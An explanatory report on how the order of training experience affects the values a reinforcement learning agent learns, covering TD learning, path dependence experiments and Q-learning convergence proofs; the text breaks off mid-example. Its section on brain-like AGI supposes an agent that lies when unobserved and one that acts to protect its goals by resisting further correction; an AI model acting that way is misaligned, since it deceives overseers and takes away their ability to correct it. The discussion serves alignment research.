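# How the order of training experience shapes the values a reinforcement learning agent learns

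## Reward functions, value functions and how one is learned from the other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Programmers decide what earns reward but do not supply the correct actions, which they often do not know. Most agents also learn to estimate how good each situation is in the long run, and use that estimate to choose actions. Two agents with the same reward can have different experiences, or the same experiences in a different order. Mathematical and experimental work has so far only partly established how much these differences change what the agents end up pursuing.

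### States, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes as a loop in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent receives a state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

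One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The state is its battery charge, either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to its charger. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3.

The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. For the can robot, it would fit in a few lines of reward code, which anyone with access could read and edit. Sutton and Barto treat the reward function as part of the environment, even when it is computed inside the robot's body, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. They also advise designers to reward only what they want achieved. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them and still lose the game. Sutton and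 Barto would instead put hints about how to do the task in the agent's starting policy or starting value estimates. Two agents with identical reward code can therefore differ before they have any experience.

An agent that looked only at the next reward would do badly at most tasks. Its objective is therefore the return, the sum of all future rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

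The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and later rewards count more as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to a return of 10.

### Why a value function belongs to a policy

A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent will choose each action in each state. Each policy has two value functions.

- The state-value function v_π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π from there on.
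- The action-value function q_π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a first, and follows π after that.

The π in those definitions indicates that a state's value depends on the policy the agent follows. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives an example in which events can take three courses from a state, with returns of 5, 10 and −5. One policy leads to them 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the time, so the state is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 0.5. Another policy leads to them 20, 70 and 10 per cent of the time, which makes the same state worth 7.5, even though the rewards along each course are identical.

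A grid world in Sutton and Barto's chapter shows the same thing on a slightly larger scale. The agent moves around a five-by-five board and gets a reward of −1 for bumping into the edge. Any move out of a special cell A gives a reward of 10 and puts the agent on the bottom row, four cells below. With γ = 0.9 and an agent that moves at random, A has a value of 8.8. This is less than the immediate reward of 10 because the agent lands next to an edge and will probably bump into it. If the agent instead learns to walk straight back up to A every time, it collects 10 on every fifth step, and the value of A becomes 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4. The value nearly triples because the agent's behaviour changes, even though the reward function stays the same.

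The reward function and the environment's dynamics together determine a single optimal value function, which is the value function of the best possible policy. An agent that reached it would hold the same estimates whatever training experience led it there. Whether real agents reach it depends on how they learn.

### Learning the estimate

The agent does not know v_π. It keeps an estimate, V, and corrects it as experience comes in. The basic method is temporal-difference learning, which changes the estimate after every single step:

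V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent left, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached. The term r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of s, based on one more step of experience than the old one. The whole bracket is the error, and the step size α sets how much of it the agent corrects in one update.

Take the can robot again. Suppose it currently rates a high battery at 10 and a low battery at 6, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. It searches, finds two cans, and its battery drops from high to low. The update is:

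V(high) ← 10 + 0.1 × [2 + 0.9 × 6 − 10] = 10 + 0.1 × (−2.6) = 9.74

The robot's value estimate fell even though it earned a positive reward, because two cans and a low battery were together worth 7.4, less than the old estimate of 10.

The fresh estimate contains V(s′), which is itself a guess, and this is the first way the order of experience can affect the learned values. In a simple two-step task, the agent moves from X to Y with no reward, then from Y to the end with a reward of 1. Both estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and there is no discounting. If the agent updates X first, V(X) stays at 0 because V(Y) is still 0, and V(Y) then rises to 0.5. If it updates Y first, V(Y) rises to 0.5 and V(X) then rises to 0.25. The difference in V(X) is temporary in this example, because repeating the two updates often enough brings both estimates close to 1 in either order.

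In actor-critic learning, the agent learns both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). After each step, the algorithm computes the error in the brackets above. A positive error means the action turned out better than the critic predicted, so the algorithm makes that action more likely in future. A negative error makes it less likely. The algorithm also uses the error to correct the critic. The actor in turn shapes what the critic learns, because it determines which states the agent visits and the critic learns only from those states.

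A robot with two battery levels can keep its value estimates in a table with one entry per state. This does not work for a robot that sees through a camera, because it will hardly ever receive exactly the same image twice. Its designers instead use function approximation, in which a model, today usually a neural network, computes the value of any state from far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. Correcting the estimate for one state therefore also changes the estimates for others, including states the agent has never met. The agent needs this to generalise, but it also means that learning about one situation can spoil what the agent had learned about another.

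Many agents with neural networks also have a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the training program samples repeatedly. Since the samples mix old and new steps, the agent learns from events in a somewhat different order from the one in which they happened. But the buffer holds only steps the agent took, so a narrow early policy limits the variety of the data.

### Reward, value and what an agent pursues

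In ordinary speech, a person's values are what the person cares about. In reinforcement learning, a value function predicts future reward under a policy, and its predictions can be inaccurate. In this report, "learned values" has a third meaning, namely what the trained agent actually pursues, including in situations it was never trained on. In many agents, the value function strongly influences that behaviour. Some methods train a policy without a value function, and the resulting agents still pursue some things and avoid others.

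In most designs, the reward function affects the agent's choices only through training. The agent receives a reward after it acts, and the learning rule then adjusts the value estimates or the policy for next time. If programmers deleted the reward code after training ended, such an agent would behave exactly as before.

The gap between the reward function and the value function matters most in unfamiliar situations. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares a negative reward for lying with a negative reward for getting caught lying. If a supervisor caught every lie during training, both would produce the same record of rewards. A value function that marks down lying would fit that record perfectly, and so would one that marks down getting caught. The two would assign different values to a lie that no one would notice, but the training rewards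 don't determine which one the agent learns. Byrnes claims more generally that many value functions fit any actual history of rewards but differ in situations outside it.

### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes is interested in this because of a brain-based proposal for how artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) might work. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* credits him with recasting the whole brain as two interacting systems, one that learns over a lifetime and one, mostly hardwired, that sets the goals and reward signals for that learning. In *Two subsystems*, an earlier post in the same series, Byrnes puts more than 90 per cent of the brain in the Learning Subsystem, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. The rest, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It holds the innate drives, which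 make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

In the artificial version, programmers write the steering part. Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, where they can put whatever they like. The agent learns nearly everything else, including a world-model, which represents how things are and what leads to what, and a value function. The value function starts out random, and something like temporal-difference learning shapes it as rewards come in. To decide what to do, the agent uses its world-model to think of a plan, and the value function rates the plan. The agent carries out plans that rate well and drops plans that rate badly. This happens before any reward arrives, so the agent's behavior in a new situation depends on the learned estimate. Byrnes uses the term inner alignment for a value function that rates plans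 in line with the reward they would actually bring, and he does not expect this to happen by default.

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and Byrnes describes the algorithm as yet to be invented. Training history nonetheless matters most in this kind of system. Byrnes attributes the abilities of today's language models overwhelmingly to imitation of human text, which gives them a great deal of human-like behaviour before any reward is applied. A brain-like AGI would start without that behaviour, so all its values would come from its reward function and its experience.

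The reward function is plainly necessary for learning. Byrnes observes that if programmers set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero at all times, it would produce random moves forever. It is unclear from this example whether the reward function alone determines what the agent learns, and Byrnes gives reasons on both sides.

The order of training experience may affect what the value function learns. When a reward arrives, the learning algorithm can only assign credit for it to concepts that the world-model already contains. Byrnes compares this to a man who is punched by one identical twin and becomes nervous around the other. Early in training the world-model contains no concepts, so it seems that the same reward could attach to one thing if it came before the agent had grasped the relevant idea, and to another if it came after. A capable agent might also act to protect its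 goals, since most goals are easier to achieve if they stay in place. If an agent became competent while its value function was still wrong, it might resist further correction, and what it had learned by then would matter a great deal.

Byrnes argues that the effects of an agent's early environment should mostly fade. A brain-like AGI keeps learning for as long as it runs, and it will eventually run in the real world, which its programmers do not control. He compares it to a child who leaves home, lives for years in a distant city and takes up the habits and beliefs that work there. As a first approximation, he says, the agent's eventual behaviour depends on its innate disposition, chiefly the reward function, and on the details of the real world, not on its childhood environment. He offers this as a starting-point mental model and supports it with the analogy and the fact that learning continues.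 Neither rules out that an agent's early values might lead it to avoid the experiences that would have changed them.

A reward function may not fully determine the values an agent learns from it. Suppose two agents of the same kind learn from the same reward function in the same world, but have their experiences in a different order. If they end up with the same values, someone who understood the reward function and the world well enough could in principle have predicted those values. If they end up with different values, and further training does not close the gap, the agents show path dependence, which means that the course of training has a lasting effect on their values even though the reward function stays fixed. Knowing the reward function would then not be enough to predict either agent's values.

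## What counts as path dependence

AI safety researchers use "path dependence" to mean how sensitive a trained model's behaviour is to the details of its training. These details might be a neural network's random starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), the step size, or small differences between two companies' training programs. The definition is broad enough to cover almost anything that programmers could change.

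Path dependence includes lasting differences between agents that arise from the order of their experiences, from having different experiences, or from chance. A question about the order of experience concerns only order effects, in which two agents with the same reward function, architecture and pool of experience end up lastingly different because they met that experience in different orders.

The trained agent is F(w, D, σ, u), where w stands for the starting weights, D for the pool of experience, σ for its order and u for every other random choice during training. The notation omits the reward function and the architecture because they never change. A test of order changes σ and keeps D fixed, while w and u either stay the same or vary in the same way under both orders.

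*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the basic reason why order can matter, which is that applying update A and then update B to a neural network can lead to different weights from applying B and then A. This can happen even with a single number. Suppose two agents each start with an estimate of 0 and use a step size of 0.5. Both have one experience that pulls the estimate towards 0 and another that pulls it towards 10, but in opposite orders. The agent that gets the 0 first ends at 5, and the other ends at 2.5. If both then go through the same further experiences, the difference fades because each update halves the gap.

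Experimenters can't train an agent forever, so they have to decide how long a difference must persist before they call it lasting. A difference that persists for a million steps might still disappear after a billion.

### Order, content and chance

Two agents' training can differ in which experiences occur, in the order of those experiences and in random factors. These differences are hard to separate in ordinary reinforcement learning, because an agent's own actions determine much of what it experiences. Suppose programmers train two agents on the same two levels of a game, in opposite orders. The agent that starts on level 1 learns to jump there, and on level 2 it reaches high platforms that the other agent never sees. The programmers changed only the order of the levels, but this also changed which experiences the agents had. A lasting difference between the agents would be path dependence,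 and perhaps only part of it would be an order effect.

Chance enters training through the random seed, a number that starts the program's random number generator. The seed typically determines the starting weights, the agent's exploratory moves and the samples from the replay buffer. *GzDRL* (2026) reports that, on a simulated hovering task, five training runs with the same seed produced agents with identical weights. Five runs with different seeds produced final returns with a standard deviation of about 7 per cent of their average. Identical results from the same seed are not evidence against path dependence, because a training process could be extremely sensitive to its seed and still produce the same result every time that seed is used.

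A very small random difference can make two training runs diverge. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied partly trained networks, changed one copy slightly, and then trained both copies on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the copies to different solutions. The same change later in training usually had no such effect. These were image and language networks that did not learn from rewards, but swapping two of an agent's early experiences also changes its weights slightly, which might cause the same kind of divergence whatever the experiences contain. A difference between one pair of agents trained in different orders therefore doesn't show that either order favours either outcome. To show that, experimenters need to train agents with many seeds for each order.

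Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the effect of data order from that of starting weights by trying every combination of the two. They took BERT, an existing language model, and trained it further on fixed sets of labelled sentences. For each of three tasks, they combined 25 sets of starting weights for the model's last layer with 25 data orders, giving 625 runs per task. Weights and order contributed about equally to the variation in scores. On a paraphrase recognition task, the standard deviation of scores was 0.061 over all runs. It averaged 0.058 among runs with the same starting weights and 0.059 among runs with the same data order.

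Fixing either the order or the starting weights barely narrowed the spread, which suggests that the success of a given order depended mostly on the starting weights it was paired with. The best and worst of the 25 orders did differ significantly on average, but the best and worst of 25 will tend to look different even if no order is really better. Order can change how an individual run turns out without favouring any particular outcome over many runs. Only a consistent tendency would help someone who knew the order, but not the starting weights, predict what an agent would learn.

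### How much agents vary with the seed

Seeds strongly affect results in deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) conducted ten trials in which they trained a simulated animal to run, using the same algorithm and settings and changing only the seed. They averaged the trials in two groups of five. The two average learning curves differed so much that a statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which researchers would normally take as evidence of two different algorithms.

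Newer algorithms' results still vary from run to run. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran 100 seeds on each of dozens of simulated control tasks. They measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the possible range of scores. On 21 tasks where the better runs of every algorithm made progress, the gap averaged 29 per cent for PPO and 20 per cent for SAC, two widely used algorithms, and 12 per cent for TD-MPC, the steadiest of the four compared. In their supervised learning experiments, where networks learned from labelled examples, the gap never exceeded 5 per cent.

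Those figures cover whole training runs, so an agent that learned slowly and then caught up would still count as different. But the runs still differed at the end of training, with a gap over the last 100,000 steps of 33 per cent for PPO and 25 per cent for SAC. On a pendulum swing-up task, the PPO runs split into two groups, and 30 per cent of the runs failed.

This much variation makes experiments on order unreliable when they use only a few seeds. *CRAX* (2026) gives figures from 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average score was about ±90 per cent of that average with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five.

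Every seed of a given task used the same reward function, so the reward function alone did not determine how well the agents learned. This result is weaker evidence about the values they learned, because an agent with a low score may be competently pursuing something else or may have failed to learn. Some of the failed agents might also have recovered with more training.

### Value estimates, behaviour and goals

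The course of training might change an agent's value estimates, its behaviour in training, or the goals it pursues in situations unlike those in training. Any one of these can change without the others changing.

Suppose two agents always pick the action they value most. If one values going left at 10 and going right at 5, and the other values them at 7 and 5, their estimates differ but both go left. If instead one values left at 5.1 and right at 5.0, and the other has these numbers reversed, their estimates are almost the same but they go in opposite directions.

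Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how far behaviour can diverge when agents choose with some randomness. In their setting, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(q/α), where q is its estimated value and α, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. It follows from their result that if two agents' estimates for a state differ by at most Δ, then

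KL divergence between their choices ≤ 2Δ/α

The KL divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The same gap in value estimates can barely affect behaviour or largely determine it, depending on the temperature. In the second example above, Δ is 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the bound is 0.2, and one agent goes left 52.5 per cent of the time while the other does so 47.5 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.01, the bound is 20, and one agent nearly always goes left while the other nearly always goes right.

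Agents with similar scores can also behave differently. Hussing and colleagues compared three successful agents from separate runs of one algorithm on a running task. One began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. All three were pursuing what the programmers rewarded, so they differed in method, and we can't infer from this whether their goals differed.

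Differences in goals may not appear during training. Byrnes's two value functions for lying, for example, differ only in the value they assign to a lie that nobody will notice. To find out whether the order of training affects goals, experimenters therefore have to put the agents in new situations where the possible goals lead to different choices.

### Properties that researchers group together

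Researchers who use the broad definition have split it into several properties. They suspect that these tend to go together, but have not shown it. Six of them bear on the order of experience:

- variance across runs, or how much trained agents differ when only the seed changes
- distinct clusters, or whether the agents fall into a few separate types instead of spreading along a continuous range
- stability, or whether an agent that joins one type early on stays in it despite small disturbances
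- mid-training predictiveness, or how well a half-trained agent's properties predict those of the finished agent
- sensitivity to early intervention, or how much a deliberate change early in training alters the result
- survival of circuits, or whether the parts of the network that perform a particular computation early in training still perform it at the end.

Scores can vary without forming clusters. Tanaka and Mahmood's scores formed two groups on some tasks, but on others they had a single, sometimes lopsided peak. Clusters can also be temporary. Halfway through training, some agents might pursue coins while others pursue anything yellow, but all of them might later develop a better way of recognising objects that removes the difference. Someone who stopped training halfway through would conclude that path dependence was strong.

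Agents' values can also vary little between seeds and still be highly sensitive to intervention. Suppose a thousand agents, each with its own seed, train on randomly ordered levels and all end up pursuing coins. Random ordering almost never produces a long opening run of levels in which every coin is red, but if programmers arranged such a run, the agents might pursue red objects from then on. The variation between seeds reflects only the paths that ordinary training is likely to take.

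Being able to predict a finished agent from a half-trained one is weak evidence of path dependence on its own, because every agent may develop in the same way, in which case order has no effect. The evidence is stronger when outcomes vary. Dodge and colleagues could often identify the worse language models early in training, so the differences between models had already appeared by then.

A network's circuits can also change without its goals changing, and vice versa. A network could replace an early circuit with a more efficient one that produces the same choices. It could also keep its early circuit for recognising coins while later training changes whether the agent seeks them.

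### Forgetting, lost plasticity and misgeneralized goals

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. An agent might master chess, train only on Go, and then be unable to play chess. An agent that learned Go first would forget Go instead, so order matters at that point. But if both agents then practise both games and become equally good at them, no order effect remains. Forgetting can also reduce path dependence, because it erases the effects of early training.

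Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. After training on fifty games, for example, an agent might take far longer to learn another game than a new agent would. If this happened regardless of the order of the games, it would not be an order effect. But loss of plasticity could still cause an order effect if the agent lost its ability to learn before correcting an early mistake.

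Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues an unintended goal that earned full reward in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, agents trained on levels with the coin always at the end still ran to the end after experimenters moved the coin. If agents made this mistake with every seed and every order of levels, the misgeneralization would not be path dependent, and someone could predict it without knowing the order of training.

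### Experiments that isolate the effect of order

The most direct test is to record a set of experiences and train copies of one agent on them in different orders. Because the dataset is fixed, the agent's choices cannot affect what it learns from next. An agent that comes to avoid a room still receives all the recorded experiences of that room. Any difference between the copies must come from the order or from chance, and repeated runs with different seeds can separate the two.

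*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Three student models started as copies of one base model and learned to imitate the same archive of rollouts, which are recorded attempts at tasks from an earlier reinforcement learning run. Each student trained on every rollout once, in chronological, reverse or shuffled order. On all four benchmarks, chronological order reproduced the original run's progress most closely and reverse order least closely. Final performance also depended on the order.

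How much the data is reordered may also matter. According to *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), shuffling the data from an online run slightly made no significant difference to models trained on it, but shuffling it more lowered their performance.

Such differences may not last. Chronological order ends with rollouts from the original model at its most skilled, while reverse order ends with rollouts from when it was least skilled. The students may simply resemble whatever they imitated last, like the estimate that ended at 5 or 2.5. Training every student on further passes through the archive, all in the same shuffled order, would help settle this.

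A second design is to branch from a shared checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained network. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to various points, made two copies of each, and finished training the copies with different data orders and random alterations to the images. They then blended the two copies' weights in various proportions. They counted the copies as having reached the same solution if no blend made noticeably more errors than the copies did.

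Copies made at the start of training reached different solutions for all but the smallest network. Copies made after 3 per cent of training for one network, and 20 per cent for a larger one, reached the same solution whatever the order. Researchers can therefore use branching to find when order stops affecting the result. But these networks learned from fixed, labelled images, and the blending test doesn't measure how the copies would behave in unfamiliar situations.

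A third design separates an agent from its data by giving one agent's experience to another. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) had an active agent play Atari video games while a passive agent learned from the active agent's play. Both agents learned from the same batches in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. Across 57 games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of situations on average.

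The same experiences in the same order therefore did not produce the same agent. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure largely to actions that rarely appear in the data. If the active agent overrates such an action, it tries it and discovers its mistake, but the passive agent can't try the actions it overrates. The gap between the agents disappeared when half of the passive agent's training data came from its own play. Other researchers have used a similar design, giving one agent's replay buffer to a fresh agent, to test whether early experience causes damage.

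Fixed datasets stop agents from influencing their own data, but this result shows that they also stop agents from correcting their own mistakes. In another version of the experiment, a trained agent went on learning from the play of a frozen copy of itself, and its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games. Learning from fixed data isn't always so unstable. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports variances across random seeds for agents that learned to reach goals from fixed datasets, and these correspond to standard deviations of only about 3 to 8 percentage points in success rate. Still, the same change in the order of experience may affect agents trained on fixed datasets more or less than it affects agents that act for themselves.

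The most relevant design for studying goals swaps the order of whole training stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then a different object in a second stage. In their basic version, each maze held only one object, so the same reward function covered both stages, giving 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other move. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first.

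When the two training objects shared a colour or a shape, reversing the stages could significantly change the agents' final preferences. But order accounted for a fairly small part of the overall variation, since a statistical model that ignored it predicted preferences almost as well as one that included it. Brown and Young used one seed for each combination of stages. They argue that symmetries among the many combinations partly make up for the lack of extra seeds, but chance could still explain part of the difference in any single comparison.

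Invented numbers show how a fuller test would work. Suppose experimenters train 20 agents in one order and 20 in the other, each with its own seed, on the same pool of recorded experience. In new situations, 14 agents from the first group pursue goal A, against 5 from the second. The proportions are 0.70 and 0.25, a difference of 0.45. The standard error, which indicates how much that difference would typically vary from one set of seeds to another, is

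√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.14

The difference is about three standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce it. Chance still strongly affects whether each agent adopts goal A, since six agents in the first group did not adopt it and five in the second did. If these proportions were the true probabilities and the experimenters had trained only one agent in each order, they would have seen no difference about 40 per cent of the time. Another 7 or 8 per cent of the time, they would have concluded that the wrong order favoured goal A.

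To find out whether the difference lasts, the experimenters would give all 40 agents the same additional training, in the same order, and test them again. If 13 agents from the first group and 6 from the second still pursued goal A, that would suggest lock-in, a learned state that further training under the same conditions does not undo. If the numbers were 10 and 9, the original difference would probably have been temporary.

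## When the order of experience stops mattering

The strongest case against path dependence is a theorem about Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

where the maximum is over all the actions b available in s′. The agent therefore estimates the return from acting as well as possible from then on, even if it is exploring at random when it collects the data.

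Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal action values, on four conditions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and its rewards are bounded.
- The agent stores its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each state-action pair.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
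- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/n on the nth update meets this condition.

None of these conditions concerns the order in which the agent visits states or tries actions. One experience doesn't have to lead to the next, so the agent could learn from a step in an office and then from one in a car park. The theorem wouldn't cover a schedule in which programmers looked at the outcomes in advance and kept postponing the unlucky ones, but it covers almost any other. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof that Q-learning converges.

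### Why there is only one limit

The optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q*(s′, b)]

Here R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, and E is an average over the states that might come next. The right-hand side defines a rule, T, that turns any table of estimates into a new table.

Suppose two tables differ by at most 10 in any entry, and γ is 0.9. The value of the best action in any given state then also differs by at most 10 between the tables. Averaging over next states can't widen that gap, multiplying by γ cuts it to 9, and the rewards are the same for both tables. In general,

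largest gap between TQ₁ and TQ₂ ≤ γ × largest gap between Q₁ and Q₂

Mathematicians call a rule like this a contraction. Applying it 22 times would bring a gap of 10 below 1. Two different tables can't both satisfy the Bellman equation, because T would have to leave both unchanged and also move them closer together.

The equation contains only the reward function, the environment's dynamics and the discount rate, so these determine the values that learning converges to. Two agents with the same optimal values might still behave differently if two actions tie for best, but they would earn the same return on average.

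A Q-learning agent can't apply T directly because it doesn't know the outcome probabilities. In 1994 Tsitsiklis analysed each update as a small, noisy step that moves one table entry towards the value T would give it. Over many updates the noise averages out, and the contraction brings the estimates to the one limit.

### Two rewards in two orders

The earlier example, in which two agents start from 0 and see a 10 and a 0 in opposite orders, also shows why the step size matters. If the two numbers are rewards for an action that immediately ends the task, the action's value is its average reward.

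| Step size | 10, then 0 | 0, then 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 → 5 → 2.5 | 0 → 0 → 5 |
| 1/n | 0 → 10 → 5 | 0 → 0 → 5 |

With a step size of 1/n, the estimate is the plain average of the rewards so far, which is the same in any order. With a constant step size of 0.5, the agents' estimates end up 2.5 apart, but giving both agents the same ten further rewards in the same order would shrink the gap by a factor of 1,024, to about 0.002.

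With a constant step size, recent rewards count more than earlier ones. If the step size is 0.5, then after two rewards the latest has a weight of 0.5 in the estimate, the one before it has 0.25, and the starting estimate has the remaining 0.25. Each new reward halves all the older weights, so this kind of averaging can't explain any lasting influence of early experience on an agent.

Shrinking step sizes can remove order effects more slowly than a constant step size does. In the two-step task from earlier, the agent moves from X to Y for no reward and then from Y to the end for a reward of 1. Suppose it updates X before Y on every pass, with a step size of 1/n on the nth pass. Its first update of X uses Y's initial estimate of 0, and that 0 stays in the average. After ten passes, V(X) is 0.9, while an agent that updates Y first reaches the correct value of 1 on its first pass. With a constant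 step size of 0.5, the gap between the two agents after ten passes would be only 0.005. The theorem guarantees that the gap will eventually close, but not within any particular training run.

### Visits and step sizes

If an agent stops trying an action, its estimate for that action stops changing, so an unlucky early reward can make it avoid the action permanently. Watkins and Dayan say that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in their setting unless the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. Singh and colleagues pointed out in 2000 that convergence proofs for on-policy methods, which learn the value of the policy the agent is following, have to describe the agent's exploration in more detail, because its actions affect the updates themselves.

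The visiting condition also excludes the situations that matter most for an agent's goals. Byrnes's two value functions for lying assign different values only to lies that nobody notices. The theorem applies to these lies only if the agent told them infinitely often in training and was rewarded for them according to the reward function, in which case the rewards would determine their value. For a state the agent has never visited, a table contains only the starting estimate, so the theorem does not cover off-distribution behaviour.

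An agent's experience is finite, but it can replay its record of that experience repeatedly. Watkins and Dayan noted that if an agent did this endlessly, with suitable step sizes, its estimates would converge to the optimal values for a world where outcomes occur as often as they do in its record. Two agents with the same experiences on record would therefore learn the same values, even if they had collected those experiences in different orders. They would still disagree if one had seen an action fail twice in ten tries and the other had seen it fail five times, because their records would contain different outcomes.

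The step-size condition has two parts. The steps must add up to infinity because otherwise the agent never fully discards its starting point. After n updates, the starting estimate still has a weight of

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ)

If the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to only 1, and this product never falls below about 0.29. An agent that started at 0 and received a reward of 10 every time would level off at 7.1. The first reward would also permanently keep a weight of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for the second and less for each later one. Early experience has a lasting advantage here because the agent stops learning too soon.

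The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum so that the noise dies away. With a constant step size, the estimates keep fluctuating with each lucky or unlucky outcome, but this doesn't create lasting path dependence in a table. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) proves that, if there is a single optimal policy, the estimates converge to a unique probability distribution, whose average differs slightly from the optimal values by an amount that depends on the step size. Two agents compared at the same moment will usually differ a little, but experience from the distant past doesn't affect which has the higher estimates.

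### Shared weights and a fixed policy

Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table. The simplest alternative to a table is linear function approximation. The designers choose some features of a state, such as a robot's battery charge and its distance from the charger, and the agent learns a weight for each. It estimates the state's value by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

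In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that linear temporal-difference learning still converges to a single limit if the agent's policy never changes. The policy has to keep bringing the agent back to every state, the step sizes have to shrink as before, and no feature can be a linear combination of the others. The agent must also learn from each state in proportion to how often its policy visits it.

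The argument is again a contraction, but the gap between two sets of estimates is now their root-mean-square difference, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. Looking one step ahead shrinks the gap, on average, to at most γ times its previous size, and fitting the results as closely as the features allow can't widen it again. The limit is usually not the true value function, since the features may be unable to represent it. For the simplest form of the method, the limit's error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times that of the best possible fit, or about 2.3 times when γ is 0.9.

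The requirement about how often the agent learns from each state is essential. Suppose an agent has a single weight, w, and its estimates for two successive states are w and 2w. All rewards are 0, so both states are really worth 0. If the agent only ever updates the first state, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update gives

w ← w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

Starting from 1, the weight passes 2,000 within a hundred updates, and starting from −1, it falls below −2,000 just as quickly. An agent that followed its policy would also visit the second state and correct the estimate there. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that estimates can diverge in this way when states are sampled at frequencies unrelated to the policy. A replay buffer full of data from older policies, or a curriculum limited to a few situations, can also change those frequencies.

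### When the policy follows the estimates

An agent that is trying to earn more reward changes its actions as its estimates change, and this changes which states count most in the fit. The estimates therefore have a separate limit for each policy.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon studied SARSA(0), an on-policy relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. While the policy stays the same, the weights move towards that policy's limit. If a different action starts to look best before they get there, the policy changes and the weights move towards another limit. Gordon proved that the weights eventually stay within a bounded region, although they may oscillate inside it forever. Gordon also notes that the bound is too loose to show that the resulting estimates are any good.

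*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) presents a task small enough to work by hand. The agent makes one choice, left or right. The left path goes through states L1 and L2, with rewards of 0, +1 and −1, for a total of 0. The right path goes through R1 and R2, with rewards of 0, +3 and −1, for a total of 2, so right is better.

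From these rewards, the true values are 0 for L1, −1 for L2, 2 for R1 and −1 for R2. But the agent has only one estimate for L1 and R2 together, and one for R1 and L2 together. The best fit for each is an average, weighted by how often the agent visits the two states. If it goes right on a share ρ of its runs, the estimates are:

- L1 and R2: (1 − ρ) × 0 + ρ × (−1) = −ρ
- R1 and L2: ρ × 2 + (1 − ρ) × (−1) = 3ρ − 1

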